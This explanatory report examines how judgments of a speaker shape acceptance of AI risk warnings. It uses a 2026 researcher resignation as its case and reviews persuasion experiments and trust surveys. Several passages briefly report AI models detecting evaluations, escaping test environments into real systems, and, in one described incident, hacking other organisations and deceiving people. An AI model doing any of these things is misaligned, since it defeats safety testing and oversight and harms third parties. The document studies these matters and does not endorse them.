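# How Judgments of the Speaker Affect Which AI Risk Arguments Are Taken Seriously

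## Judging the speaker and judging the argument

Most people hear warnings about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) from a particular person, such as a researcher, a campaigner or the head of a company. Listeners often judge that person before they have looked at the reasoning, based on things like age, employer, tone of voice and known associates. Researchers who study persuasion call this judgment source credibility, meaning how far a listener thinks a speaker is able and willing to tell the truth about the subject. It matters more than usual for AI risk because many of those who give warnings are young or have worked for the companies they criticise, and legislators who cannot test the warnings themselves still have to decide how to respond.

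### The Coxon resignation

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in seven posts on X. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its main competitor is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Coxon wrote that he had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage at which a new model learns from vast amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, adding that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. According to an Associated Press summary in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Coxon accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying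 AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry altogether.

Coxon is British, 27 years old and a mathematician by education, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Greek newspaper To Vima. Sources disagree on how long he had been at Anthropic. He said four months in *Scoop*, an interview for the news site Axios (Mills, 2026). The political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote "six weeks on the job" in a reply reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026). The personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a report that Coxon joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most and fits neither figure well. On any of these accounts, he did most of the three years' work at OpenAI.

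The Associated Press reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. That probably overstates the number of people, since X counts views and one person can view a post several times. Mills reported over 115 million views for the announcement on 9 September, Forlini (2026), in Fortune, reported over 150 million a day later, and by 13 September paddo found 169 million views and 790,000 likes. For comparison, paddo gives 6 million views for Jan Leike's May 2024 post about leaving OpenAI over safety, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026.

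In paddo's view, the message was the same in all three cases, and Coxon's spread further because colleagues still employed at the companies publicly agreed with him. That may well be part of the reason, but three resignations are too few to separate it from other things that had changed. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems, and the Wall Street Journal had published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the posts appeared.

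The reply that drew the most attention came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). "Jacob is correct here," Hubinger wrote. He said that people at the company sincerely think AI might wipe out humanity, and he put the chance at more than 10% over the next ten years. According to Stanciuc, he also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) included his view that the current risk is low, which is easy to overlook beside the 10% estimate. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the moment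 called for "extreme caution".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also came close to agreeing. On 12 September, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted him as saying that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, it could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said, "We need to slow down." On 13 September, he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo quotes this remark but points out that the agreement does not extend to the remedy. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Amodei had written in an essay the day before the CNN remark that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

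### Observations, reports of belief and predictions

It is unclear which of Coxon's claims Hubinger was agreeing with. Coxon's posts and interviews mix three kinds of claims: what he saw or heard himself, what he says his colleagues believe, and what he expects to happen. A listener has to check each kind differently.

Coxon's observations are fairly modest. He told Mills that models recognise when someone is testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He told the Wall Street Journal that many people in the industry now use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame". He described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helps people justify pressing on. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which fits awkwardly with his headline charge. So when he calls the company irresponsible,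 he is judging the race itself and what he thinks it will lead people to do, rather than reporting a particular breach there. His observations are the easiest of his claims to test, at least in principle, since other employees can confirm or deny them and companies keep records of how their models behave under test.

In the thread's most quoted line, Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while "the same people express fear privately". This is partly testimony and partly inference, since he heard the remarks but infers the belief. The claim about belief is also broader than his fuller account. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon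 Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*, which retells the Journal interview, reports him saying that many staff at OpenAI have not fully absorbed the stakes.

A report of what people believe can be checked by asking them, and in this case several of the people concerned responded unprompted. Their replies are good evidence that Coxon did not invent the mood at Anthropic. They are weaker evidence of how common it is, because people who disagreed or wanted to avoid publicity could stay quiet. Hubinger's statement also matches Coxon's sentence less closely than "Jacob is correct" suggests. Coxon gave a deadline three or four years away but no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability over ten years. Someone could share Hubinger's view and still think extinction before 2030 very unlikely. paddo's own summary already loses this difference, giving Hubinger's estimate of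 extinction as over 10% "this decade".

Coxon also makes predictions that no witness can confirm today. He expects superhuman systems before long, able to "hack anything", transform whole fields in a night, and gain power and resources of their own. According to Crowdfund Insider, he told the Journal that even some of the shortest forecasts now seem believable to him, and that people could lose effective control of events before 2028. He also gave Mills a prediction about people: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." When Hubinger says that he too expects a serious chance of catastrophe, listeners gain a second forecast from someone at the same company who has seen much of the same evidence, but they still don't know the outcome. They can examine the reasoning behind the forecasts and check whether people who forecast in this way have been right before.

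A few of Coxon's statements fit none of the three kinds because they are about what ought to happen. He wrote that the last phase of the race "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning that a private company should not make that decision in its internal chat. Forlini objected that Coxon never says what anyone is supposed to do. That is somewhat unfair given his post about a temporary ban, though the post's wording, "may require", falls well short of a proposal. A reader can accept every observation and every forecast and still reject the ban because of its cost or because a rival country might not comply.

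### Why listeners look to the speaker

Most people cannot ignore Coxon and assess the case for AI danger directly, even though that would be simpler, and this has little to do with laziness.

The events that AI risk arguments predict have not happened. There is no record of how often superintelligent systems escape human control, and if a forecast of extinction came true, no one would be left to score it. The companies also hold much of the evidence. The public learned that models had broken out of their test environments because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to announce it, about a week apart. Outsiders cannot listen to the private conversations that Coxon describes, or go through Anthropic's research to check Hubinger's claim that it contains no plan.

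Even with the evidence available, few people could follow the technical steps. One example is the claim that models can detect when someone is testing them. Developers rely on tests to show that a model is safe to release, but a model that can detect a test may behave well during it and differently in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A layperson can follow that reasoning, but only a handful of specialists, most of whom work for the AI companies, can judge how often models behave differently and whether developers can correct for it.

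So listeners look for someone to believe. On the public radio station KLCC (2026), a news host said that a warning like Coxon's makes "it hard for us to understand how seriously we should be taking this", and asked how such a catastrophe could happen. The reporter began the answer by naming Daniel Kokotajlo and identifying him as a former OpenAI researcher. Headline writers also identified speakers by their work. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) both give Hubinger's employer but not his name. The headline of Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* goes on to introduce him as a 27-year-old researcher.

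### Epistemic trust, and the cues that feed it

Philosophers and psychologists use the term epistemic trust for relying on someone else for knowledge one cannot check, because that person seems to have expertise, integrity and goodwill. Expertise means that the speaker knows the subject. Integrity means that they report what they know honestly, including the parts that weaken their case. Goodwill means that they have the listener's interests at heart, or at least the public's. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* similarly lists good sense, good character and goodwill as the qualities that make a speaker believable. A speaker can easily have some of these qualities and lack others. An able researcher may slant their account to protect an employer, and a candid, kindly person may be wrong about machine learning.

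Unlike source credibility, epistemic trust is something a listener does. It means relying on a speaker for the answer. A listener can judge a speaker highly credible and still check the claim instead.

Trust in a source also differs from the credibility of a message, which is how believable the claim itself seems, given its content and what else the listener knows. Someone might consider Hubinger competent and completely honest and still find a 10% chance of extinction unbelievable. Someone else might have no trust in AI companies and still accept that their models broke out of test environments, because a company has little to gain by inventing an embarrassing incident. The two judgments also affect each other, since listeners more readily believe an odd claim from a speaker they trust and think less of a speaker whose claim sounds absurd. A survey that asks only whether people believe a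 warning therefore cannot show whether they were judging the speaker or the content.

How much each part of trust matters depends on the kind of claim. To rely on Coxon's observations, a listener mainly needs to trust his integrity, but also needs some assurance that he was in a position to see what he describes. The length of his stay at Anthropic, six weeks or four months, therefore affects what he can say about the company. To rely on his reports of belief, a listener needs the same things and also needs to trust that he is being fair to the colleagues whose private remarks he passes on. Predictions are harder because they require expertise, and it is not obvious which kind. Coxon worked on pretraining, not alignment, as paddo notes. Skill at training models does not necessarily make someone good at forecasting what societies and companies will do with them.

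Listeners can rarely observe expertise, integrity or goodwill directly, so they rely on cues, which are features of the speaker or the delivery that they use as shortcuts to judge a claim. Four cues come up often in arguments about AI warnings, and Coxon's critics and defenders used all four.

Age is one cue people use to judge a speaker, together with the degrees, posts and publications that usually come with it. In this report, an uncredentialed person is someone who lacks these. Another cue is whether the speaker is an insider, meaning a current or former employee of a company that builds the most capable AI models. Insider status can make a speaker seem more or less credible, because a job at Anthropic, for example, gives access to evidence and also a possible motive to talk up the product. A third cue is affiliation, which covers the groups a speaker belongs to or takes money from. In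 AI, critics most often name effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning and that funds a large share of the work on AI risk.

The remaining cue is enthusiasm, or how excited or alarmed the speaker sounds. Speakers know that listeners use this cue, and they adjust how they sound. Coxon told Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly" in an interview where he also defended the expectation of possible human extinction. If he is right that executives choose sensible phrasing for the press and express their fear in private, listeners can infer little about a speaker's beliefs from a calm public manner.

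## How listeners combine speaker and argument: the experiments

Psychologists have measured the effect of such cues since the 1940s. They usually give everyone the same message, vary only the name attached to it, and compare people's opinions afterwards, so any reliable difference in opinion comes from the name. The classic experiments used messages about exams, submarines and answering machines, so applying their results to warnings about AI takes some inference.

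### The same article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, ran the best-known early experiment, using a history class at Yale. The students first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, which also asked how trustworthy they found a long list of writers and publications. Five days later, one of the experimenters came in as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets of four articles, each with its supposed source printed at the end. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. About 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1% for *Pravda*.

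Hovland and Weiss then counted how often students moved towards an article's conclusion and subtracted the cases where they moved away. The net change was 23.0% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The gap varied a lot by topic. On submarines, the net change was 36% for the trusted source and zero for the distrusted one, while on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist produced a slightly larger net change than *Fortune* magazine. Only 61 students took part, and each read four articles, so the results for single topics are rough.

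Students learned the facts about equally well from trusted and distrusted sources, averaging 3.36 and 3.26 correct answers on a four-question quiz. But among students who had not already agreed with the article's position, 50% thought the facts justified the conclusion when the author was trusted, compared with 37% when the author was distrusted. Someone could likewise understand Jacob Coxon's warning well enough to pass a test on it and still be unmoved because of who he is.

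Every article had a named source, so Hovland and Weiss could not tell whether Oppenheimer's name had added to an article's effect or *Pravda*'s had reduced it. They noted this themselves, and it matters for interpreting the recent experiments on AI.

### What decides whether a listener studies the argument

An expert source made a large difference in some later experiments and none in others. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo explained this with the elaboration likelihood model, and Shelly Chaiken independently developed a similar explanation, the heuristic-systematic model. In both models, people can change their minds by studying the arguments or by relying on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise. Which they do depends on their motivation and ability.

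In *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken and Ledgerwood explain the process in terms of confidence. A listener has some confidence in their current judgment and wants to reach a certain level before settling the matter. They try to close the gap with as little effort as possible, so they begin with a cue and a rule of thumb learned from experience, such as "experts know best". If that makes them confident enough, they stop. Otherwise, they go on to the arguments, provided they have the time, attention and background knowledge.

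People want more confidence in their judgments when the stakes are higher, so they study arguments about things that will affect them. Surprise can also make them study an argument, by reducing the confidence they already have. Maheswaran and Chaiken found in a 1991 experiment that readers with little at stake normally relied on the cue, but studied the message closely when its content clashed with what the cue had led them to expect. An uncredentialed speaker with an unexpectedly good argument might benefit from this, if the audience keeps listening long enough to notice.

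Someone who cares a great deal about the answer but lacks the knowledge or time to assess the argument still has to rely on cues about the speaker. A legislator with ten minutes and no technical training is in this position when they hear that AI could kill everyone, however seriously they take the possibility.

As Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe it, the elaboration likelihood model treats cues and arguments as alternative routes to persuasion, while their own model lets a listener use both at once. If the listener studies the argument, it may outweigh the cue, or both may support the same conclusion and reinforce each other. The cue may also change how the listener understands the argument.

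People can also study an issue carefully without being open-minded. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment in which participants expected to discuss a social issue with a partner whose opinion they already knew. Participants primed to think about getting along with people moved much closer to the partner's opinion than those primed to seek the right answer, although the two groups wrote down equal numbers of thoughts about the issue. People who want to protect an existing belief can be just as selective about which rules of thumb they use. When an expert agrees with them, they may rely on the rule that experts can be trusted, and when the expert disagrees, on the rule that outsiders are unreliable. This habit is closely related to cultural cognition, in which people fit their beliefs to those of their group.

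### The exam proposal

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the two-route account by varying the arguments, the source and the listener's stake in one experiment. They told 145 University of Missouri students that the university was considering policy changes, and played each a recording in favour of a compulsory exam in the student's main subject before graduation. Half heard that the changes would start the following year, so they might have to sit the exam. The other half heard that nothing would change for ten years, after they had left.

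The recording also gave either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones. The strong arguments used statistics and data, such as a recovery in test scores at universities that had brought in the exam. The weak ones relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author's who had taken a similar exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The students heard that the recording was based on a report by either a local high school class or the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor.

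The table gives each group's average attitude on a standardised scale, where higher numbers mean more support for the exam. Students who heard no recording scored −0.18.

| Arguments and source | Exam starts next year | Exam starts in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, Carnegie Commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

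Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments raised support by about 1.1 points compared with weak ones, averaged over the two sources, and the expert source added only about 0.1. Among students whom the exam would never affect, the expert source raised support by about 0.7 points and strong arguments by about 0.3. These students supported the exam more after reading the Carnegie Commission's weak arguments than after reading the high-school class's strong ones, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

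The students also rated how qualified the author was, on a scale from 1 to 11. The expert source scored 6.8 and the high-school class 5.7. The quality of the arguments made a bigger difference. The author scored 7.6 when the arguments were strong and 4.9 when they were weak. So the students judged the author's competence by what they heard as well as by the label. A speaker without credentials can therefore earn some credibility by arguing well, but only from people who are listening to the argument.

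Other experiments have found the same pattern. In two experiments by Chaiken (1980), students with a stake in the issue responded to the number of arguments, while those with no stake responded to whether they liked the speaker. Petty and colleagues objected that people can notice that a message contains six arguments instead of two without thinking about any of them, so the number alone could have persuaded people. In their own experiment, they therefore kept the number fixed at eight. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann later repeated the test with magazine advertisements. A sports celebrity's endorsement mattered more to students with little interest in the product, and the quality of the arguments mattered more to those with a lot of interest.

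These replications came largely from the researchers who had proposed the two models. A later review of a wider set of experiments, *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010), supports a narrower version of the claim. It combined 54 sets of data from experiments that had tested people's attitudes at least twice after a message. In these data, motivation and ability changed the source's influence only when people had no earlier opinion on the subject and could not form one from the message. Under those conditions, the source's influence also faded quickly.

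Many people who hear about AI risk for the first time are probably close to those conditions. If they have never considered whether a model could escape its developers' control, they have no settled opinion about it and may not be able to form one from a technical argument. Coxon's age or employer should make less difference to people who have followed the debate for years, because they already have an opinion and the background to judge new arguments.

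### When careful listeners still rely on the speaker

The exam experiment suggests that getting people to care enough to study an argument might overcome prejudice against the speaker, at least when the argument is clearly strong or clearly weak, as the arguments in that experiment were. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing*, added a message that mixed strong and weak arguments, so that even a careful reader could not easily tell how good the case was.

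Participants read a favourable description of a new telephone answering machine, the XT-100, attributed either to *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or to a promotional pamphlet from the retailer Kmart. To raise the stakes, the researchers told some participants that they belonged to a small group whose opinions would count heavily, and that the machine would go on sale in their area. They told the others that they belonged to a large group whose individual opinions did not matter much, and that the machine would go on sale elsewhere.

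As in the earlier experiments, participants with little at stake relied on the source and gave little attention to the quality of the arguments. Those with more at stake responded to the arguments when these were clearly strong or weak. When the source's credibility conflicted with the quality of the arguments, as when *Consumer Reports* gave weak reasons, they relied on the arguments alone.

When the arguments were mixed, the source influenced the high-stakes participants even though they thought hard. The researchers had asked everyone to write down their thoughts about the product. High-stakes participants who believed they were reading *Consumer Reports* had more favourable thoughts about the same mixed description than those who believed they were reading the Kmart pamphlet, and these thoughts shaped their final opinion. The source also affected their opinion directly, as it did for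 people who were hardly thinking.

*The Role of Mood and Message Ambiguity* (1994) reports a second experiment with a similar result, though the effect depended on the reader's mood. Researchers put students into a happy or a sad mood and then gave them a message from a highly credible source. When the message was ambiguous, the source influenced the sad students' thoughts more than the happy students'. Two experiments with consumer products and student readers are fairly weak evidence for a general rule, but the mechanism is plausible. Journal reviewers face much the same problem when they see a prominent author's name on an uneven manuscript.

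Of the classic results, this one most closely matches the situation of someone judging an AI forecast. Warnings like Coxon's mix observation with prediction, and outsiders cannot see much of the evidence that would settle them. For example, a reader who trusts Coxon may see models' ability to detect when they are being tested as a sign that safety tests are close to worthless, while a reader who thinks he is exaggerating may see it as a technical problem that developers will solve, as they have solved others. Both could study the question for an hour and become more confident in their original view.

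Both might also believe they had judged the argument on its merits. Chaiken and Ledgerwood note that people can apply rules of thumb without being aware of it, so asking people whether the speaker's identity influenced them is not much use. Urging the public to think harder about AI risk would not necessarily help either. Clearer evidence would probably help more, because careful readers in the answering-machine experiment discounted the source when the arguments were plainly good or bad.

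Motivated readers do seem better at telling a good cue from a poor one. In another experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, students were told about a poll in which 80% of their fellow students supported or opposed a new exam. The poll had surveyed either ten people or a thousand. Students whom the exam would affect gave more weight to the larger poll, while the others followed the majority regardless of the poll's size.

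### Whether distrust wears off

Hovland and Weiss questioned their students again four weeks later and found that the gap in net agreement between trusted and distrusted sources had vanished. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen from 23.0% to about 12%, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen from 6.6% to 14%. Researchers call such a delayed rise the sleeper effect. The name comes from wartime research in which an army film appeared to change soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days.

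Hovland and Weiss suggested that people gradually stop connecting an argument with its source. They preferred this to the more obvious explanation, that people remember the argument but forget who made it, because many of their students could still name the source when asked. A reader might remember that *Pravda* had published something about submarines, but no longer think of *Pravda* when someone asks about submarines.

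The sleeper effect proved hard to reproduce, and by the mid-1970s some reviewers had concluded that it did not exist. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) later combined 72 data sets from experiments on messages that came with a reason for distrust. It reported changes as multiples of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. On this scale, 0.2 is a small effect.

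In the typical experiment, agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21 over about two weeks. Agreement with messages from distrusted sources rose by 0.08, but so did agreement among people who had read no message. On average, then, trusted sources lost their advantage over time, but messages from distrusted sources did not become more persuasive.

Kumkale and Albarracín found a genuine sleeper effect under narrower conditions. Agreement rose by about 0.25 when people had both the motivation and the ability to think about the arguments, and learned of a reason for distrust only afterwards. Presumably they had already taken in the arguments by then. Even then, the clearest results came from disclaimers stating that the message was wrong. When the source was the only reason for distrust, agreement changed by −0.02 if people knew the source in advance and by 0.09 if they learned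 it at the end, and neither figure is clearly different from zero.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people will come to accept a warning they first dismissed. News reports about AI warnings tend to identify the speaker in the headline, before the reader has seen any argument. A reader who decides then that Coxon is too young to take seriously will probably not change their mind just because a month has passed. Hovland and Weiss also doubted that the effect would occur when people link a speaker and a position so closely that they cannot think of one without the other. The best-known people in the AI debate may already be linked to their positions in this way.

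The same review found that distrust made messages less persuasive but did not usually make them backfire. Immediately after reading a message from a source they had reason to doubt, people were 0.19 closer to the message's position than people who had read nothing. Of the 26 data sets that allowed this comparison, only one showed the opposite effect, and it was negligible. Most of the data came from American students reading about subjects that mattered little to them, so the result may not hold for a bitterly contested public issue.

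### Experiments in which the label hardly mattered

Two recent experiments seem at first to contradict all of this. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read a short argument about one of four policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, and the researchers corrected factual errors. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the argument, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

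The arguments moved people's support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made little difference. The message was 1.04 points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one, and 0.11 points more persuasive than with no label, but neither difference was statistically significant. The label also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. Most people believed the label they saw (95% for the AI label and 89% for the human one), so missing or doubting it doesn't explain these results.

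The paper's title is somewhat more definite than its data justify. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two labels runs from the AI label making the message 2.89 points less persuasive than the human label to making it 0.80 points more persuasive. That range includes a loss of two points, which would be about a fifth of the message's effect. When the researchers left out people who had not believed the label, the estimated loss rose to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, gives the participants' average age as 40, so an older audience might respond differently.

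Boissin, Costello and Alonso reported a similar result in 2025 from conversations instead of written messages. They asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, and then had a chatbot argue against it with facts and evidence. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI tool and others that they were talking to a human expert, and also varied whether the chatbot used a human-like conversational tone. People became less confident in their beliefs, by amounts that did not differ significantly between the versions. Boissin and colleagues concluded that the chatbot succeeded because its messages were compelling, whoever people thought they were talking to.

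### Why the results differ

Part of the answer is which sources the researchers compared. Hovland and Weiss compared people almost every student trusted with people almost none did. The recent experiments compared an AI with a human expert, and Gallegos and colleagues described both as experts. People can fully believe such a label without distrusting either author.

Across the experiments that Kumkale and Albarracín reviewed, a message from a trusted source was no more persuasive than the same message with no source, a comparison that was missing in 1951. They suggest that readers assume a source is credible unless given a reason to doubt it. If so, the difference in persuasiveness between Oppenheimer and *Pravda* came mainly from distrust of *Pravda*, and a label that arouses no distrust should have little effect, which is what Gallegos and colleagues found.

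The content of the messages probably mattered too. In both recent experiments, people read clear, factual arguments in settings that encouraged attention. In the conversations, they also discussed something they personally believed, with a chatbot that responded to their reasons. Students in a comparable position in the exam experiment scored 0.64 when strong arguments came from an expert commission and 0.61 when they came from a high-school class, so the classic research would also have predicted a small effect. Gallegos and colleagues raise the possibility that content mattered, and warn that an AI label might have a larger negative effect on more personal or emotional messages.

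Another explanation is that the older experiments exaggerated the effect of the source. Many were small, and small experiments that get published tend to overstate effects. The gap in Hovland and Weiss's class may have been smaller than it appeared, but it is unlikely to have been only a product of small samples, since Kumkale and Albarracín found across dozens of data sets that messages from a trusted source were more persuasive than messages that came with a reason for distrust. The finding about ambiguous arguments is more open to this criticism because it has been tested far less often.

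The experiments suggest that a speaker's identity matters most when listeners actively distrust the speaker, cannot assess the argument, and face ambiguous evidence. AI warnings often meet all three conditions. The label "Anthropic researcher" may have little effect on someone with no strong feelings about AI companies. But someone who already believes that the companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products may discount the warning much as they would one from *Pravda*.

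Neither of the recent experiments tested this, because both used speakers who seemed expert and arguments that clearly favored one side. They also didn't vary the speaker's motives, for instance by having someone argue against their own interests. A more informative experiment would give people the same AI forecast, with either solid or mixed evidence, from a source they trust, a source they distrust or no source. If the two-route account is right, the distrusted source should reduce the forecast's persuasiveness most when the evidence is mixed, even among people who read it carefully.

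## What surveys and message tests show about AI messengers

Most Americans say they do not trust the people who run AI companies, and most also say they worry about a danger that several of those people have warned about. Researchers measure trust with polls that ask people whom they trust, and persuasion with message tests that record how people respond to something they read or hear.

### Scientists in general and AI scientists

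Scientists as a group are a useful baseline. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Their average trust in scientists, based on twelve questions, was 3.62 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and no country had low trust overall.

Three of the qualities the survey measured match the parts of epistemic trust. Scientists scored 4.02 for competence, 3.58 for integrity and 3.55 for benevolence, or goodwill. Their lowest score, 3.33, was for openness to other people's views. While 78% of people thought scientists were qualified to do important research, only 57% thought most scientists were honest. Most of the others chose the midpoint of the scale, and 11% called scientists dishonest.

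People rate AI scientists less favourably than other scientists, at least in the United States. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked national samples of adults to rate their agreement with 13 statements from 1 to 5. They asked about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555 people) and February 2025 (1,716 people), and about climate scientists in November 2023 (1,538 people). The table gives some of the average scores, and higher scores are always more favourable.

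| Perception | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Do not cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Do not cause unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

The public rates AI scientists lower than scientists in general, by about a quarter of a point on competence and by more than half a point on trustworthiness and shared values. Defending an AI researcher by listing their technical achievements therefore addresses the smaller of these doubts.

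The lowest score, for unintended consequences, is harder to interpret. It counts against AI scientists, but it is also close to what people who warn about AI say. Someone who gave a low score might readily believe an AI scientist who called the field dangerous.

Politics made little difference to these views. In 2025, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with gaps of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists two years earlier. Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become politicised in the US, "at least not yet".

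That may be changing. In May, Axios (2026) quoted John Gerzema, who heads the Harris Poll, as saying that all the AI firms in its annual reputation survey except Anthropic had "shifted to the right." He was talking about companies, and people may see individual scientists differently. Still, listeners may now be more likely to see a warning from an Anthropic employee as partisan than when Walter and colleagues did their survey.

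### Companies and the people who run them

Leaders of AI companies get much lower ratings. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published about three weeks after Coxon resigned, 45% of US adults had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some, and 3% had a lot.

Young adults are no more trusting. In an August 2026 poll, *CNBC* asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" and listed nine executives. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* that Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, with 35% trusting him. OpenAI's Sam Altman got "don't trust" from 69% of respondents, and Alex Karp of the data company Palantir got it from 81%.

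Some of this distrust may be aimed at the speaker's job more than at the person. In a January 2026 poll for the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026), 30% of respondents viewed Altman unfavourably and 26% favourably, while 44% had no opinion of him, compared with only 18% for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Many people who hear a warning from Altman probably know little about him except that he heads an AI company, and are reacting to that.

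Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on joint research with Bentley University, measures trust in businesses that use AI, most of which do not build it. In 2026, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. Republicans were the most trusting political group, at 35%, though their trust had also fallen.

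Attitudes outside the US are also fairly negative. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though they think far worse of tobacco and gambling companies. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

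The question about the public's interests measures goodwill, while *CNBC*'s measures how people expect executives to behave. The question in YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), dated 13 November, is broader and mentions no particular conduct. None of these questions measures whether people believe these leaders when they say AI is dangerous.

Many Americans distrust the leaders and also worry about the danger. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders, at least 47% must have held both views. The poll does not show why they were concerned. The leaders' warnings may have contributed despite the distrust, or people may worry partly because they distrust the people in charge of the technology.

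### Replacing famous names with an incident

Campaigners often point out that the heads of AI companies are themselves worried. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes dial tests of this argument with focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reaction to each part of the message.

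In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so the argument's main failure was in convincing people that the danger was real.

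In the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious removed the three names and described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations and used deception. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that future dangers that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real.

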